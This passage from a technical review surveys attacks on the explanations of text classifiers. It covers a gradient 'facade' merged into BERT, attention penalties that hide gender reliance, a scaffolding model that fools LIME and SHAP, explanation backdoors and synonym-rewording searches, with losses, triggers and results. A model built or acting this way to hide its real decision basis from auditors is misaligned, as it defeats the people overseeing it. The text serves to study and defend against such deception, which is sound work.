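A developer could run the two networks side by side and add their outputs, but anyone who opened the files would see both. Wang and colleagues therefore merge them layer by layer. BERT-base represents each token with 768 numbers and the facade uses 256, so the merged network uses 1,024. Its embedding for a token is the original's embedding followed by the facade's. Each ordinary layer multiplies by a matrix built from the two original matrices:

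$$\begin{bmatrix} W_{\mathrm{orig}} & 0\\ 0 & W_g\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} h_{\mathrm{orig}}\\ h_g\end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} W_{\mathrm{orig}}h_{\mathrm{orig}}\\ W_g h_g\end{bmatrix}$$

The zeros keep the two networks' calculations separate until the final layer adds their logits. BERT's attention already runs in parallel units called heads, so the merged layer contains the heads of both networks. Wang and colleagues also suggest ways to disguise the merged structure, but they did not investigate how well these would withstand inspection.

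For two classes, the attribution of a token in the merged model has a simple form. Let $u_i$ be the original's gradient times embedding for token $i$, taken on the difference between the logits, and let $v_i$ be the same quantity for the facade. Then

$$\tilde a_i = \frac{|u_i + v_i|}{\sum_j |u_j + v_j|}.$$

The heat map depends on whichever network has the steeper slopes, while the label depends on whichever has the larger difference between its logits.

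This is also why a developer might fine-tune the original before merging. Wang and colleagues did so in some experiments, with the loss

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{rp}}\,\mathcal{L} + \sum_j |\nabla_{x_j}\mathcal{L}\cdot x_j|, \qquad \lambda_{\mathrm{rp}} = 3.$$

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second shrinks the original classifier's attributions on every token before normalisation. One pass through the data was enough. Unlike plain merging, this step changes the classifier whose behaviour the facade is meant to hide.

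### Whether standard BERT code can run the result

Wang and colleagues write that the merged model is the same size as BERT-large and that BERT-large's code can load and run it directly. Both models use 1,024 numbers per token, but the merged model apparently has half as many layers. BERT-large has 24, and merging BERT-base with a facade layer by layer gives 12.

Layer normalisation is a more serious obstacle. It shifts and rescales each token's numbers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies a learned scale and offset. To keep the two networks separate, the merged model must normalise the original's 768 numbers and the facade's 256 numbers independently. But Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert*, a widely used implementation, normalises all of a token's numbers together.

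To see what difference this makes, suppose both parts have a mean of zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ for the original's part and $\sigma_2$ for the facade's. The variance over all 1,024 numbers is

$$\sigma^2 = 0.75\,\sigma_1^2 + 0.25\,\sigma_2^2.$$

If $\sigma_1 = 1$ and $\sigma_2 = 3$, then $\sigma^2 = 3$, and the standard code divides the original's numbers by 1.73 instead of 1, which makes them 42% too small. The learned scale cannot fully correct this, because the error differs from token to token and from text to text. A BERT with 12 layers normalises 25 times, so the facade would interfere with the original throughout the network.

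The number of attention heads also fits this design. Hugging Face's code splits the model's width evenly among the heads, so 16 heads of 64 numbers each make a width of 1,024. BERT-base has 12 heads of that size, and a facade model with four would supply the rest.

Without modification, this code would not run the merged model exactly as the paper describes. The software that Wang and colleagues released requires a modified version of AllenNLP, a language-processing toolkit, and the modifications may include split normalisation. The measured results are the same either way, because two separate networks whose outputs are added together compute the same function as the merged model. But a developer who wanted to pass the merged model off as an ordinary BERT-large would need to supply altered code with it or accept some interference between its parts.

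### Effect on predictions and heat maps

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base for four tasks. The first was labeling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The second was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third was finding the answer to a question in a passage, and the fourth was distinguishing surgeons' biographies from physicians'.

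On the film reviews, the original model was 92.7% accurate, compared with 92.8% after merging with the first-token facade and 92.2% with the stop-word facade. On the inference task, accuracy was 90.7% before merging and 90.5% or 90.4% after, depending on the facade. The merged and original models gave the same label to 99% of the 872 film-review sentences, differing on about nine, and to 98% of the inference examples. Wang and colleagues do not report how much the probabilities changed.

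The heat maps changed far more. The table gives the percentage of texts in which the highest attribution fell on the first token, or on any stop word, before and after merging. The original classifiers here were not fine-tuned to shrink their gradients.

| Task and target | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, first token | 8.3 → 99.5 | 7.9 → 98.3 | 2.2 → 2.8 |
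| Inference, first token | 0.6 → 98.3 | 1.1 → 97.1 | 0.3 → 2.5 |
| Biographies, first token | 5.8 → 97.4 | 6.4 → 87.9 | 1.0 → 2.9 |
| Question answering, first token | 0.5 → 49.0 | 0.4 → 62.7 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| Film reviews, stop words | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Inference, stop words | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Biographies, stop words | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |
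| Question answering, stop words | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |

For the film reviews, the first token's average share under the Gradient method rose from 6.2% to 67.8%. The two models agree on 99% of labels, but their heat maps were almost opposite, so at least one map is a poor guide to which words decide the label. Nobody knows the correct map for these sentences, and the original model's map may well have had faults.

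SmoothGrad did barely better than the plain Gradient method. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input removes ripples much finer than the noise, as in the two-token example. Since it barely helped here, the facade's slopes must extend about as far as the noise does. Wang and colleagues don't report the amount of noise or the exact number of copies, and wider noise might have helped.

The manipulation also worked when the film-review experiment was repeated with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time, so it does not depend on BERT's design. Under the Gradient method, the first token ranked highest in 2.1% of sentences before merging and 81.2% afterwards. The figure for stop words rose from 0.9% to 71.2%.

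A reader who sees "a" shaded darkest in the heat map of a film review is likely to suspect that something is wrong with the method or the model. The facade hides the words that matter but doesn't highlight believable ones instead. To do that, it would have to recognise plausible words in each text, such as adjectives in a review. Wang and colleagues tested only the two simple targets.

### How Integrated Gradients held up

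In most of these experiments, merging barely affected Integrated Gradients. For the film reviews, Integrated Gradients gave the first token 98.2% of the attribution in the facade alone, but only 4.2% in the merged model, compared with 3.8% in the original.

Completeness limits the facade here as it limited the ripple in $b$. If the original classifier gives both classes equal logits at the zero baseline, its attributions for the invented logits add up to 3.4. If the facade moves the difference between the logits by 0.04, its attributions add up to 0.04. Nearly all of that falls on the first token, whose share can then rise by about one percentage point. But training did not constrain the facade at the zero baseline, so its total could be larger.

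Fine-tuning the original classifier beforehand made a large difference on one task, the film reviews. Integrated Gradients then ranked the first token highest in 47.8% of sentences, while accuracy remained at 92.4%, and a stop word highest in 46.7%, while accuracy remained at 92.7%. On the inference task, the corresponding rates after the same step were only 5.6% and 6.2%.

It is hard to tell how much of the 47.8% comes from the facade. Wang and colleagues give no attributions for the fine-tuned original without a facade, and fine-tuning may have changed which words it relies on. Fine-tuning may also have made the model less confident, which would reduce the total of the original's attributions and make the facade's small contribution relatively larger.

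In the LSTM, without any such fine-tuning, the first token's average share under Integrated Gradients rose from 5.2% to 18.1%, although the proportion of sentences in which it ranked highest fell from 6.1% to 3.8%. Counting only the top-ranked word would miss the increase in average share.

### The weaker effect on question answering

On question answering, the manipulation worked much less well, and the published averages give a rough idea why. Suppose the facade supplies a fraction $w$ of the attribution in the merged model. If the two networks' contributions do not cancel, then

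$$\text{merged share} \approx w\cdot(\text{facade's share}) + (1-w)\cdot(\text{original's share}).$$

For the first token in the film reviews, the three shares are 67.8%, 99.3% and 6.2%, which gives $w \approx 66\%$. The same calculation gives between 55% and 75% for the other experiments with BERT classifiers. For question answering, it gives about 11% with the first-token facade and 10% with the stop-word facade. The first-token facade still put 94.8% of its own attribution on the first token, but its gradients were too small compared with the original model's. The loss doesn't prevent this, because it rewards the facade's attribution shares regardless of the size of its gradients.

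A share of 11.4% was still enough to rank the first token highest in 49% of cases, because the passages are long and each of the other tokens gets very little. The stop-word facade also lowered accuracy on this task, reducing the proportion of answers that exactly matched the reference from 77.0% to 73.4%.

### Two other uses of the gradient

Input reduction, like heat maps, relies on gradients. It removes the token with the lowest attribution, reruns the model and repeats this until the prediction is about to change. The few tokens that remain supposedly matter most. The stop-word facade raised the proportion of stop words among the remaining tokens from 21.7% to 61.5% for film reviews and from 16.0% to 63.1% for inference. Only stop words remained in 28.3% of the film-review sentences, up from 4.8% with the original model. A more thorough search, which keeps three candidate reductions at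 each step, raised these figures to 49.5% with the facade and 12.8% without it.

The classifier gives these leftover stop words the same label as the full sentence, but that does not mean they decided the full sentence's label. The classifier has to give every text some label, even "of the". Wang and colleagues describe reduced inputs as dominated by stop words across tasks, which holds for two of the three tasks they tested. On question answering, the proportion of stop words rose only from 24.2% to 28.1%.

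HotFlip uses gradients to change a prediction with as few word replacements as possible. It replaces the token with the largest gradient with the word that the gradient suggests will most increase the model's error, and repeats this until the label changes. In the original film-review classifier, one replacement was enough for 31.7% of sentences. With the first-token facade, 31.4% needed two, because the first replacement usually went to the first word.

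The stop-word facade had a larger effect, because HotFlip worked through the stop words before it reached words that affected the prediction. When the original classifier had also undergone the gradient-shrinking step, HotFlip needed an average of 6.6 replacements for film reviews and 5.5 for inference examples. The inference figure is harder to interpret, because HotFlip could replace only stop words in those examples. Someone who judged a classifier's robustness by the number of replacements would overrate the merged model, which is about as easy to mislead as the original once the attacker knows which words to replace.

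### Hiding gender bias in biographies

The last experiment is closest to a real audit. Wang and colleagues took biographies of surgeons and physicians and removed nine in ten of those about female surgeons and male physicians. This made gender a useful clue to the profession, so a classifier trained on the data should learn to rely on it. They then merged the classifier with a stop-word facade that they had trained on film reviews, to show that a developer can reuse a facade on a new task. Accuracy fell from 95.85% to 95.53%, a difference of one biography in the validation set of 313.

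They measured bias by the average attribution of pronouns such as "he" and "her", and compared it with the attribution of an average token:

| Method | Original | With the facade |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.017 (15% above average) | 0.006 (56% below) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.017 (17% above) | 0.007 (51% below) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.021 (43% above) | 0.023 (54% above) |

The values are small because each is a share of the total for the whole text, and the average share implies that the biographies are roughly 70 tokens long. An auditor who used the Gradient method or SmoothGrad on the merged model would find pronouns less important than other words, but Integrated Gradients would show them as slightly more important than in the original model.

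The experiment shows that a facade can push a suspicious word's attribution below the average, but it is weaker evidence that the facade hid something an auditor would otherwise have found. Before merging, the attribution to pronouns was only 15% above the average under the Gradient method, a difference few readers of a heat map would notice. Wang and colleagues also infer the bias from how they selected the biographies and from the attributions. They did not test whether the bias survived the merge by swapping "he" for "she" and recording how often the label changed.

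The choice of stop words as the target is also odd, because NLTK's list includes "he", "she" and "her". Unless Wang and colleagues removed these pronouns, the training loss rewarded attribution on them, yet their attribution fell. This is possible because the loss depends only on the total attribution across all stop words, which the facade can concentrate on "the" and "of". A facade trained specifically to avoid pronouns might hide them better.

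### Stated limits and later work

Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case stress test. They expect misleading gradients not to affect LIME and SHAP. But other attacks exploit weaknesses in both, and they were unsure whether a single model could fool every kind of explanation at once. They advise using several methods that differ as much as possible, and they left the detection and removal of a facade to future work.

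No one appears to have replicated the facade model or extended it to newer text classifiers in 2025 or 2026. Recent studies of manipulated explanations cover other attacks. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeats an older attack in which a discriminatory model fools LIME or SHAP. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) manipulates the explanations of models that match images with text, and *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (2026) does the same for detectors of fake audio, but both alter the input rather than the model.

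The evidence that a developer can make a text classifier give misleading gradients comes from one group's experiments with BERT-base and a small LSTM. Classifiers built on much larger language models may have steeper or shallower gradients, and nobody seems to have measured how large a facade would have to be to overwhelm them.

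## Whether another explanation method is safer

Switching to LIME or SHAP helps a reader who distrusts the developer only if the developer hasn't prepared for the switch. Wang and colleagues expected both methods to withstand a facade, but researchers have built other models that mislead readers of LIME, SHAP and attention weights. Some of these attacks reduce accuracy more than others.

### Attention weights

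Researchers have looked for gender bias in occupation classifiers by checking how much attention falls on words such as "she" and "he". Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, defeated this check by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda\log(1-q)$$

Here $q$ is the share of attention on a list of forbidden words, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty adds $4.6\lambda$ to the loss when the share is 99%, $0.69\lambda$ at 50%, and $0.01\lambda$ at 1%. The rest of the loss still rewards accuracy, so training favours models that use the forbidden words while giving them little attention. In BERT, the penalty can apply to the average over the attention heads, or to the head with the largest share in case an auditor inspects the heads one by one.

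They chose tasks in which a model's accuracy shows whether it uses the forbidden words. In one, each film-review sentence came with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and every word of the review was forbidden, so a model that ignored the review could only guess. The table gives the results, in percentages, for BERT with the penalty on average attention and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Task and forbidden words | Accuracy with the words removed | Accuracy, ordinary → penalised | Attention on the words, ordinary → penalised |
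|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon or physician, gender words | 95.0 | 97.2 → 97.2 | 13.9 → 0.01 |
| Gender of a biography, gender words | 72.8 | 100 → 99.9 | 80.8 → under 0.001 |
| Film reviews, the review itself | 50.4 | 90.8 → 90.9 | 59.0 → under 0.01 |
| Reference letters, rank and percentile | 68.2 | 74.7 → 76.2 | 2.6 → under 0.1 |

The penalised model classified 91% of the reviews correctly, even though its attention made it appear to ignore the only useful words. Smaller networks sometimes lost accuracy. For example, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions fell from 76.9% to 60.6% on the same task.

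Pruthi and colleagues traced the workaround in two simpler networks. A token contributes its attention weight times its vector, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 counts as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1. The simplest network lengthened the vectors of the forbidden words, which offset their small attention weights. The LSTM instead passed information about the pronouns to neighbouring words before attention was applied. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to zero after training, the LSTM still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies.

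They also showed three graduate students 50 biographies for each of several LSTM classifiers, with words highlighted according to the classifier's attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, although both models relied on it. They rated the highlights' trustworthiness 3.00 out of 4 for the ordinary model and 2.67 for the penalised one. The study was small, but the students' answers agreed almost perfectly. Only the incriminating words lost their highlighting, while believable ones such as "medicine" kept it, unlike with the facade.

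The penalty applies only to attention, so deleting a pronoun and rerunning the model still shows whether the prediction depends on that pronoun.

### LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP rerun the model, but on inputs that no real user would submit. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* with a classifier that combines a biased model $f$, an innocuous model $\psi$, and a detector that selects which model's output to return.

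$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a bank records each applicant's gender as 1 or −1, and whether the account number is odd (1) or even (−1). LIME can make its altered copies by adding random noise to every value, which might turn an applicant with the values 1 and −1 into one with 0.63 and −1.41. The bank's program decides by gender if both values are exactly 1 or −1, and by account number otherwise. It therefore judges every real applicant by gender and practically every copy by account number, so the linear model that LIME fits to the copies gives gender a coefficient near zero.

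Slack and colleagues trained their detector on real records and altered copies. Their three tabular datasets covered 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida (the COMPAS data), 1,994 US communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. The biased models decided by race or gender alone, while the innocuous ones used a decoy feature, such as a made-up one unrelated to race.

The attack worked nearly perfectly against LIME. The decoy replaced the sensitive feature as the most important one for every test record in the first two datasets and for 91% of the loan applicants, while all decisions still matched the biased model's. For one defendant, the coefficient for race changed from −0.42 to 0 and the decoy's from 0 to 0.42.

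SHAP was harder to fool. It fills in a "missing" feature with a value from typical records, so its altered records look more like real ones. A single decoy still pushed the sensitive feature out of first place in 84 to 100% of cases. But the combined model matched the biased model's decisions for only 91% of defendants, 80% of loan applicants and 75% of communities, which may be too few for a developer who wants to keep those decisions. With two decoys, the success rate fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities. Slack and colleagues attribute the drop to SHAP's form of completeness, which tends to spread the required total over several features.

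The developer also has to guess which explanation method will be used. Models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP only sometimes fooled LIME. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment with nearly identical results, then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The product was harder to fool than either method alone, but it was tested against detectors designed for LIME or SHAP separately, and nobody had yet built one for the product. Its obvious weakness is that an attack that drives the LIME score for race to zero also makes the combined score for race zero.

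On text, LIME usually deletes words, so there are no fractional values to distinguish the copies from real inputs. Many copies are still obviously broken, such as "a solid of the midlife". But deleting "male" from the film review leaves "a solid examination of the midlife crisis", which could easily be a real review. The program has to treat that copy as real, so if the biased model relies on "male", the score will change and reveal that reliance. LIME also gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, such as this one. The detector can mistake real headlines, notes and text with typing errors for copies, and these then get the innocuous model's decision.

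SHAP, on the other hand, may be easier to fool on text than on tables. Some software replaces removed words with a special mask token, so an attacker could check for that token with one line of code instead of training a detector. Fluent rewordings of the kind *LIME-LLM* uses should be much harder to detect. These are inferences, since Slack and colleagues tested only tables.

### Tampering with a text classifier's activations

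In *Tamp-X*, Ali, Khan and colleagues (2022) attacked gradient-based and query-based explanations of text classifiers at the same time, and believed they were the first to do so. They changed the activation functions (such as ReLU), which each unit of a network applies to its summed inputs. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022), they first masked keywords at random to see how the classifiers responded, then tampered with the activation functions and evaluated the outputs. One change can disturb both kinds of explanation because activation functions affect both the gradients at a text and the scores of altered texts.

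The tampered classifiers almost always gave the same labels as the originals, but their explanations differed significantly. *Tamp-X* uses three measures. Descriptive accuracy is how well the classifier performs after the words ranked highest by the explanation are removed. Cosine similarity compares the proportions of two lists of attributions. It is 1 when the lists are proportional, but only 0.1 for (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 2). The norm is the overall size of the attributions. A change in the norm alone would not mislead anyone reading a normalised heat map, so the other two measures are better evidence.

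Ali and colleagues also found that the tampered classifiers were harder to attack with adversarial word changes, but this does not necessarily mean they are more robust. A cruder change, multiplying both logits by ten, leaves every label as it was. If deleting "solid" lowers the difference between the film review's logits from 3.4 to 1.4, the original probability falls from 97% to 80%. After the multiplication, the same deletion lowers the probability by less than one part in a million. An attacker who searches for influential words by watching the probability would see almost no change, as would an auditor who deletes words one at a time, even though the label still flips at exactly the same texts.

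*Tamp-X* shows that a developer can disrupt both kinds of explanation on text. This does not establish that a developer could hide one chosen word, such as a pronoun, from both kinds, or make the distorted explanations agree with each other. Comparing the tampered and original classifiers does not show whether LIME and the Gradient method now highlight the same words. Activation functions are also normally part of a model's code or configuration, not its learned parameters, so an auditor with the files could compare them with the standard ones.

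### Explanations that change only when a trigger is present

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Backdoors usually change predictions, and *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) points out that a text classifier with one can look fully functional if the trigger never occurs in the validation data. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, applied the idea to explanations. They fine-tuned a model on inputs with and without the trigger, using the loss

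$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L} + \lambda\, d\big(h(x),\, r_x\big),$$

where $h(x)$ is the model's current explanation and $d$ measures how far it is from a target explanation $r_x$. For clean inputs, the target is the original model's explanation. For inputs with the trigger, the attacker chooses it.

The attacker can change only the explanation, or change the prediction too and direct the analyst to the wrong part of the input. A third version changes the prediction but keeps the explanation the input would have had without the trigger. In tests on small colour images, a white square covering 1.6% of the picture made the model assign at least 99.8% of images to the attacker's chosen class, while the heat maps stayed close to the originals. SentiNet, a defence that uses heat maps to find triggers, distinguished images with the trigger from those without it at least 97% of the time for an ordinary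 backdoor, but at most 66% of the time for this one, compared with 50% for guessing.

The second experiment, on Android malware, is closer to text because an app's features are separate items, such as permissions and web addresses. Adding ten rare web addresses made the model label all malicious apps harmless, and the ten features with the highest gradient scores matched the attacker's list almost exactly. Even without the trigger, the backdoor reduced the proportion of flagged apps that were malicious from 66% to 57%.

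A backdoor trained against one explanation method mostly failed against the others, and Noppel and colleagues left a joint attack to future work. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) carried out a joint attack on image classifiers for bird photographs and chest X-rays, training single models to mislead three methods at once. The methods were the plain gradient, Grad-CAM (which uses gradients to weight the activity in a late layer) and VisualBackProp (which traces activity back through the network without gradients). The triggers were a common photo filter and the wavy pattern that appears in photographs of screens. These models predicted about as well as models trained against one method. When the methods were attacked one at a time, the success rate was 84 to 100% for Grad-CAM and 44 to 79% for the plain gradient, but Fang and Choromanska chose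 a different threshold for success for each method. All three methods use the network's internals, and none reruns the model on altered inputs as LIME does, so this joint attack covers a narrower range of methods than *Tamp-X*.

Neither paper tested text classifiers. In a text classifier, the trigger could be a rare phrase, and an auditor whose texts lacked that phrase would see the original explanations. A developer who cannot edit the audited texts would need either a phrase that already occurs in the texts whose explanations they want to change, or control over the software that prepares the texts.

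### What agreement between methods is worth

How much agreement between explanation methods proves depends on how often they would also agree on a manipulated classifier. Suppose a gradient method and LIME pick the same top word in 60% of texts for unmanipulated classifiers, and in 5% for a classifier manipulated with a facade (both figures are invented). Agreement on a text is then 12 times as likely if the classifier is unmanipulated. Disagreement is weaker evidence of manipulation. It is only 2.4 times as likely with a facade (95% of texts against 40%), because the methods often disagree even when nobody has interfered.

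The factor of 12 applies only if the developer prepared for just one of the two methods. If the developer steered both methods towards the same decoy and they now agree in 90% of texts, they agree more often on the dishonest model than on the honest one. Baniecki and Biecek describe an image experiment in which an average of three methods withstood a change to the input that fooled one of them, but the attacker had targeted only one method. Fang and Choromanska targeted three methods and misled all of them.

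Agreement between two methods also means little if the same manipulation works on both, as the facade did on the Gradient method and SmoothGrad. LIME and SHAP differ more than those two, since an attack on one often fails against the other, but both depend on the model treating altered inputs like real ones. Pairing a gradient method with a query-based one is better, because the developer has to control both the model's gradients and its outputs on altered inputs.

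Mathematically, a developer could control both gradient-based explanations and those based on altered texts, because a model's predictions on real texts don't determine its gradients or its outputs for most altered texts. The exception is an altered text that could itself be real, like the review without "male". There, the developer must either let the output reveal what the model relies on or change the model's behaviour on real texts. A developer could perhaps add a facade to a classifier like that of Slack and colleagues, so that the gradients highlight the words the innocuous model uses. It is unknown whether training could produce such a model without losing accuracy.

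No published text classifier appears to hide a chosen word from gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, SHAP and attention at once. *Tamp-X* comes closest, distorting both main kinds of explanation while leaving the labels almost unchanged. For now, agreement between a gradient method and a query-based one is reasonable evidence that the explanations haven't been manipulated if the developer could have prepared for only one of the methods, but poor evidence if the developer knew in advance which methods the auditor would run.

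## Changing the explanation by changing the text

A writer can manipulate the explanation of a text even when no one has tampered with the classifier and the explanation is computed correctly. Most things can be said in several ways, so the writer can search for a wording that keeps the same label but moves the attributions to other words. The searches in this section require access to the explanations but not to the classifier's parameters.

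*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) describes the harm that manipulated explanations could do. If a bank correctly rejects a loan but gives the wrong reason, the applicant cannot fix the real weakness in the application. A wrong reason for a correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. An explanation can also make a fair model look discriminatory by stressing race or religion, or hide a real bias by stressing harmless features.

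In the loan example, someone other than the applicant would have to edit the text, since applicants gain nothing from misleading themselves. Someone who wants to discredit a classifier has a clearer motive, and could reword a comment until the heat map is darkest on a religious term, then publish the result. Vadillo and colleagues expect readers without expertise to accept almost any explanation, but experts to accept only an ambiguous one. Text is often ambiguous in this way, because several words in a sentence can each look like a sensible reason for the label.

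### Measuring how far an explanation has moved

In "Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers", Ivankay and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem. Let $s$ be the original text, $F$ the classifier, $l$ the predicted label and $A(s,F,l)$ the list of attributions. The attacker looks for

$$s_{\mathrm{adv}} = \arg\max_{\tilde s}\; d\big[A(\tilde s,F,l),\,A(s,F,l)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_i F_i(\tilde s) = \arg\max_i F_i(s),$$

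where $d$ is a distance between two lists of attributions. The search covers only texts close to the original, which here means replacing a limited share of the words and never adding or deleting any. The condition on the right protects the label but not the probability. A rewording that lowers the classifier's confidence from 98% to 57% still qualifies.

The result depends heavily on $d$. To see why, imagine a linear classifier that adds up one weight per word. "Gripping" and "hilarious" each have a weight of 3, "funny" and "absorbing" each have 0.5, and all other words have zero. "This gripping, funny film" then scores 3.5, and so does "this absorbing, hilarious film". The attributions of the four words (ignoring the comma) are (0, 3, 0.5, 0) in the first version and (0, 0.5, 3, 0) in the second. Common measures disagree about how similar these two lists are:

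| Measure | What it compares | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | The attributions themselves | −0.01 |
| Kendall rank correlation | Pairs of words, by which of the two ranks higher | 0.60 |
| Spearman rank correlation | The rank of each word | 0.78 |
| Top-50% overlap | Which words are in the top half | 1.00 |

All four measures equal 1 for identical lists. The correlations can go down to −1, while the overlap cannot fall below 0 and averages 0.5 for two unrelated rankings. To a reader who cares which single word matters most, the explanation has changed completely, as Pearson correlation also indicates, but a reader who only wants to know which words matter at all would see no change.

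Ivankay and colleagues use Pearson correlation for the search and convert it to a distance between 0 and 1:

$$d = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{PCC}+1}{2}$$

Unrelated attributions have a distance of 0.5, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1. Robustness here is 1 minus the largest distance that any permitted rewording can produce.

Researchers also have to measure how much the text has changed. For semantic similarity, a separate network called a sentence encoder turns each version into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors shows how close the meanings are. Perplexity measures fluency with a language model, usually GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019:

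$$\mathrm{PP}(s) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(w_j \mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 130 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, the same as if there were 130 equally likely options. Clumsy text has a high perplexity. Some studies also use a grammar checker to count the new errors.

### TextExplanationFooler, step by step

Ivankay and colleagues call their search TextExplanationFooler. It first finds the words on which the explanation depends most. For each word, it sets the embedding to zero, recomputes all the attributions and measures how much they differ from the originals. It then works through the words from the largest effect to the smallest, skipping stop words.

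For each word, the program looks up the 15 nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to place synonyms close together. It discards neighbours that are stop words or a different part of speech. It then tries the rest in the text, rejects any that change the label, and keeps the one that moves the attributions furthest, if that distance exceeds the largest so far. The replacement stays in place while the program moves on to the next word. The search ends when the share of replaced words reaches a limit, which ranged up to 40% in the experiments.

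Removing the stop words from "a solid examination of the male midlife crisis" leaves five words that the program can try replacing. If each word can stay or change to one of 15 others, there are about a million possible versions, and the program tries at most 75 of them. It may miss the version that changes the explanation most, so a classifier's explanations can be less robust than the search suggests, but not more robust.

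The experiments covered five datasets (news items, fake-news articles and three sets of reviews) and six kinds of classifier, including BERT and an LSTM. The explanations were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and, where the classifier had them, attention weights. For comparison, a random attack went through the words in random order and chose synonyms at random, with the same filters for stop words and parts of speech. TextExplanationFooler lowered the correlation between the original and new attributions more than the random attack did in every combination. No kind of classifier was clearly more robust than the others under the two gradient-based methods.

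Choosing the right synonym mattered more than choosing the right word to replace. When Ivankay and colleagues replaced words in a random order but still chose the synonyms carefully, the attack was only slightly weaker. When they chose the order carefully but picked synonyms at random, it was only slightly better than the fully random attack. Many different words in a text therefore seem to offer a way to change the classifier's explanation, so an attacker doesn't need to find a particular one.

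Attention weights in BERT and similar models were more robust to attack than those in the LSTM. Ivankay and colleagues also attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately and found that heads in later layers changed more than those in earlier ones. They leave the reason to future work.

In one example, a news item about Romania offering the United States a site for a military base, "location" became "places", "romania" became "rumania", and "rumsfeld" became "clinton". These three replacements reduced the Pearson correlation for Integrated Gradients to −0.07, while the classifier's confidence that the item was world news fell only from 99% to 97%.

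### How much of the change is due to the search

Replacing words at random also changes explanations, so the effect of searching for replacements is only the difference between the changes from searched and random replacement. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports results for both. Its program, ExplainFooler, ranks words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, not the explanation. It takes candidate replacements from each word's 50 nearest neighbours and rejects texts whose sentence vectors are too far from the original's. For each number of replaced words, it keeps the version whose explanation differs most from the original's.

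The program measures that movement in one of two ways. The first, the L2 norm, is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions. The second is the shift in the explanation's centre of mass,

$$\mathrm{LOM} = \frac{\sum_t t\, a_t}{\sum_t a_t},$$

where $a_t$ is the attribution of the word at position $t$. In the linear example, the centre moves by 0.71 of a position. This is a crude measure, because very different explanations can have the same centre, and the centre can jump wildly when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel in the denominator.

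The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the original and new attributions on 500 sentences from SST-2, a standard collection of film-review sentences. The attributions come from Integrated Gradients, and the search uses the L2 norm. In each cell, the first figure is for the search and the second is for a random choice among acceptable rewordings.

| Words replaced | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Adversarially trained BERT |
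|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| 10–20% | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.43 / 0.52 |
| 20–30% | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| 30–40% | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.35 / 0.43 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.36 |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT, and RoBERTa is a version with more thorough pretraining. In a 20-word sentence, "under 10%" means one word. With DistilBERT, replacing that word lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.65 if the program chooses the replacement, and to 0.80 if it is chosen at random. So more than half of the 0.35 drop occurs even with a random replacement. Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero, which makes the averages somewhat too high.

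The figures for randomly chosen synonyms are perhaps more worrying for someone reading a heat map that nobody has tried to manipulate, because even an ordinary synonym noticeably changed the ranking of the words.

The choice of distance strongly affected the search. With the centre of mass instead of the L2 norm, the correlation for DistilBERT at under 10% was 0.78, hardly better than random choice. But on news items classified by RoBERTa, the centre of mass lowered the correlation more than the L2 norm did (0.68 against 0.73, with 0.82 for random choice).

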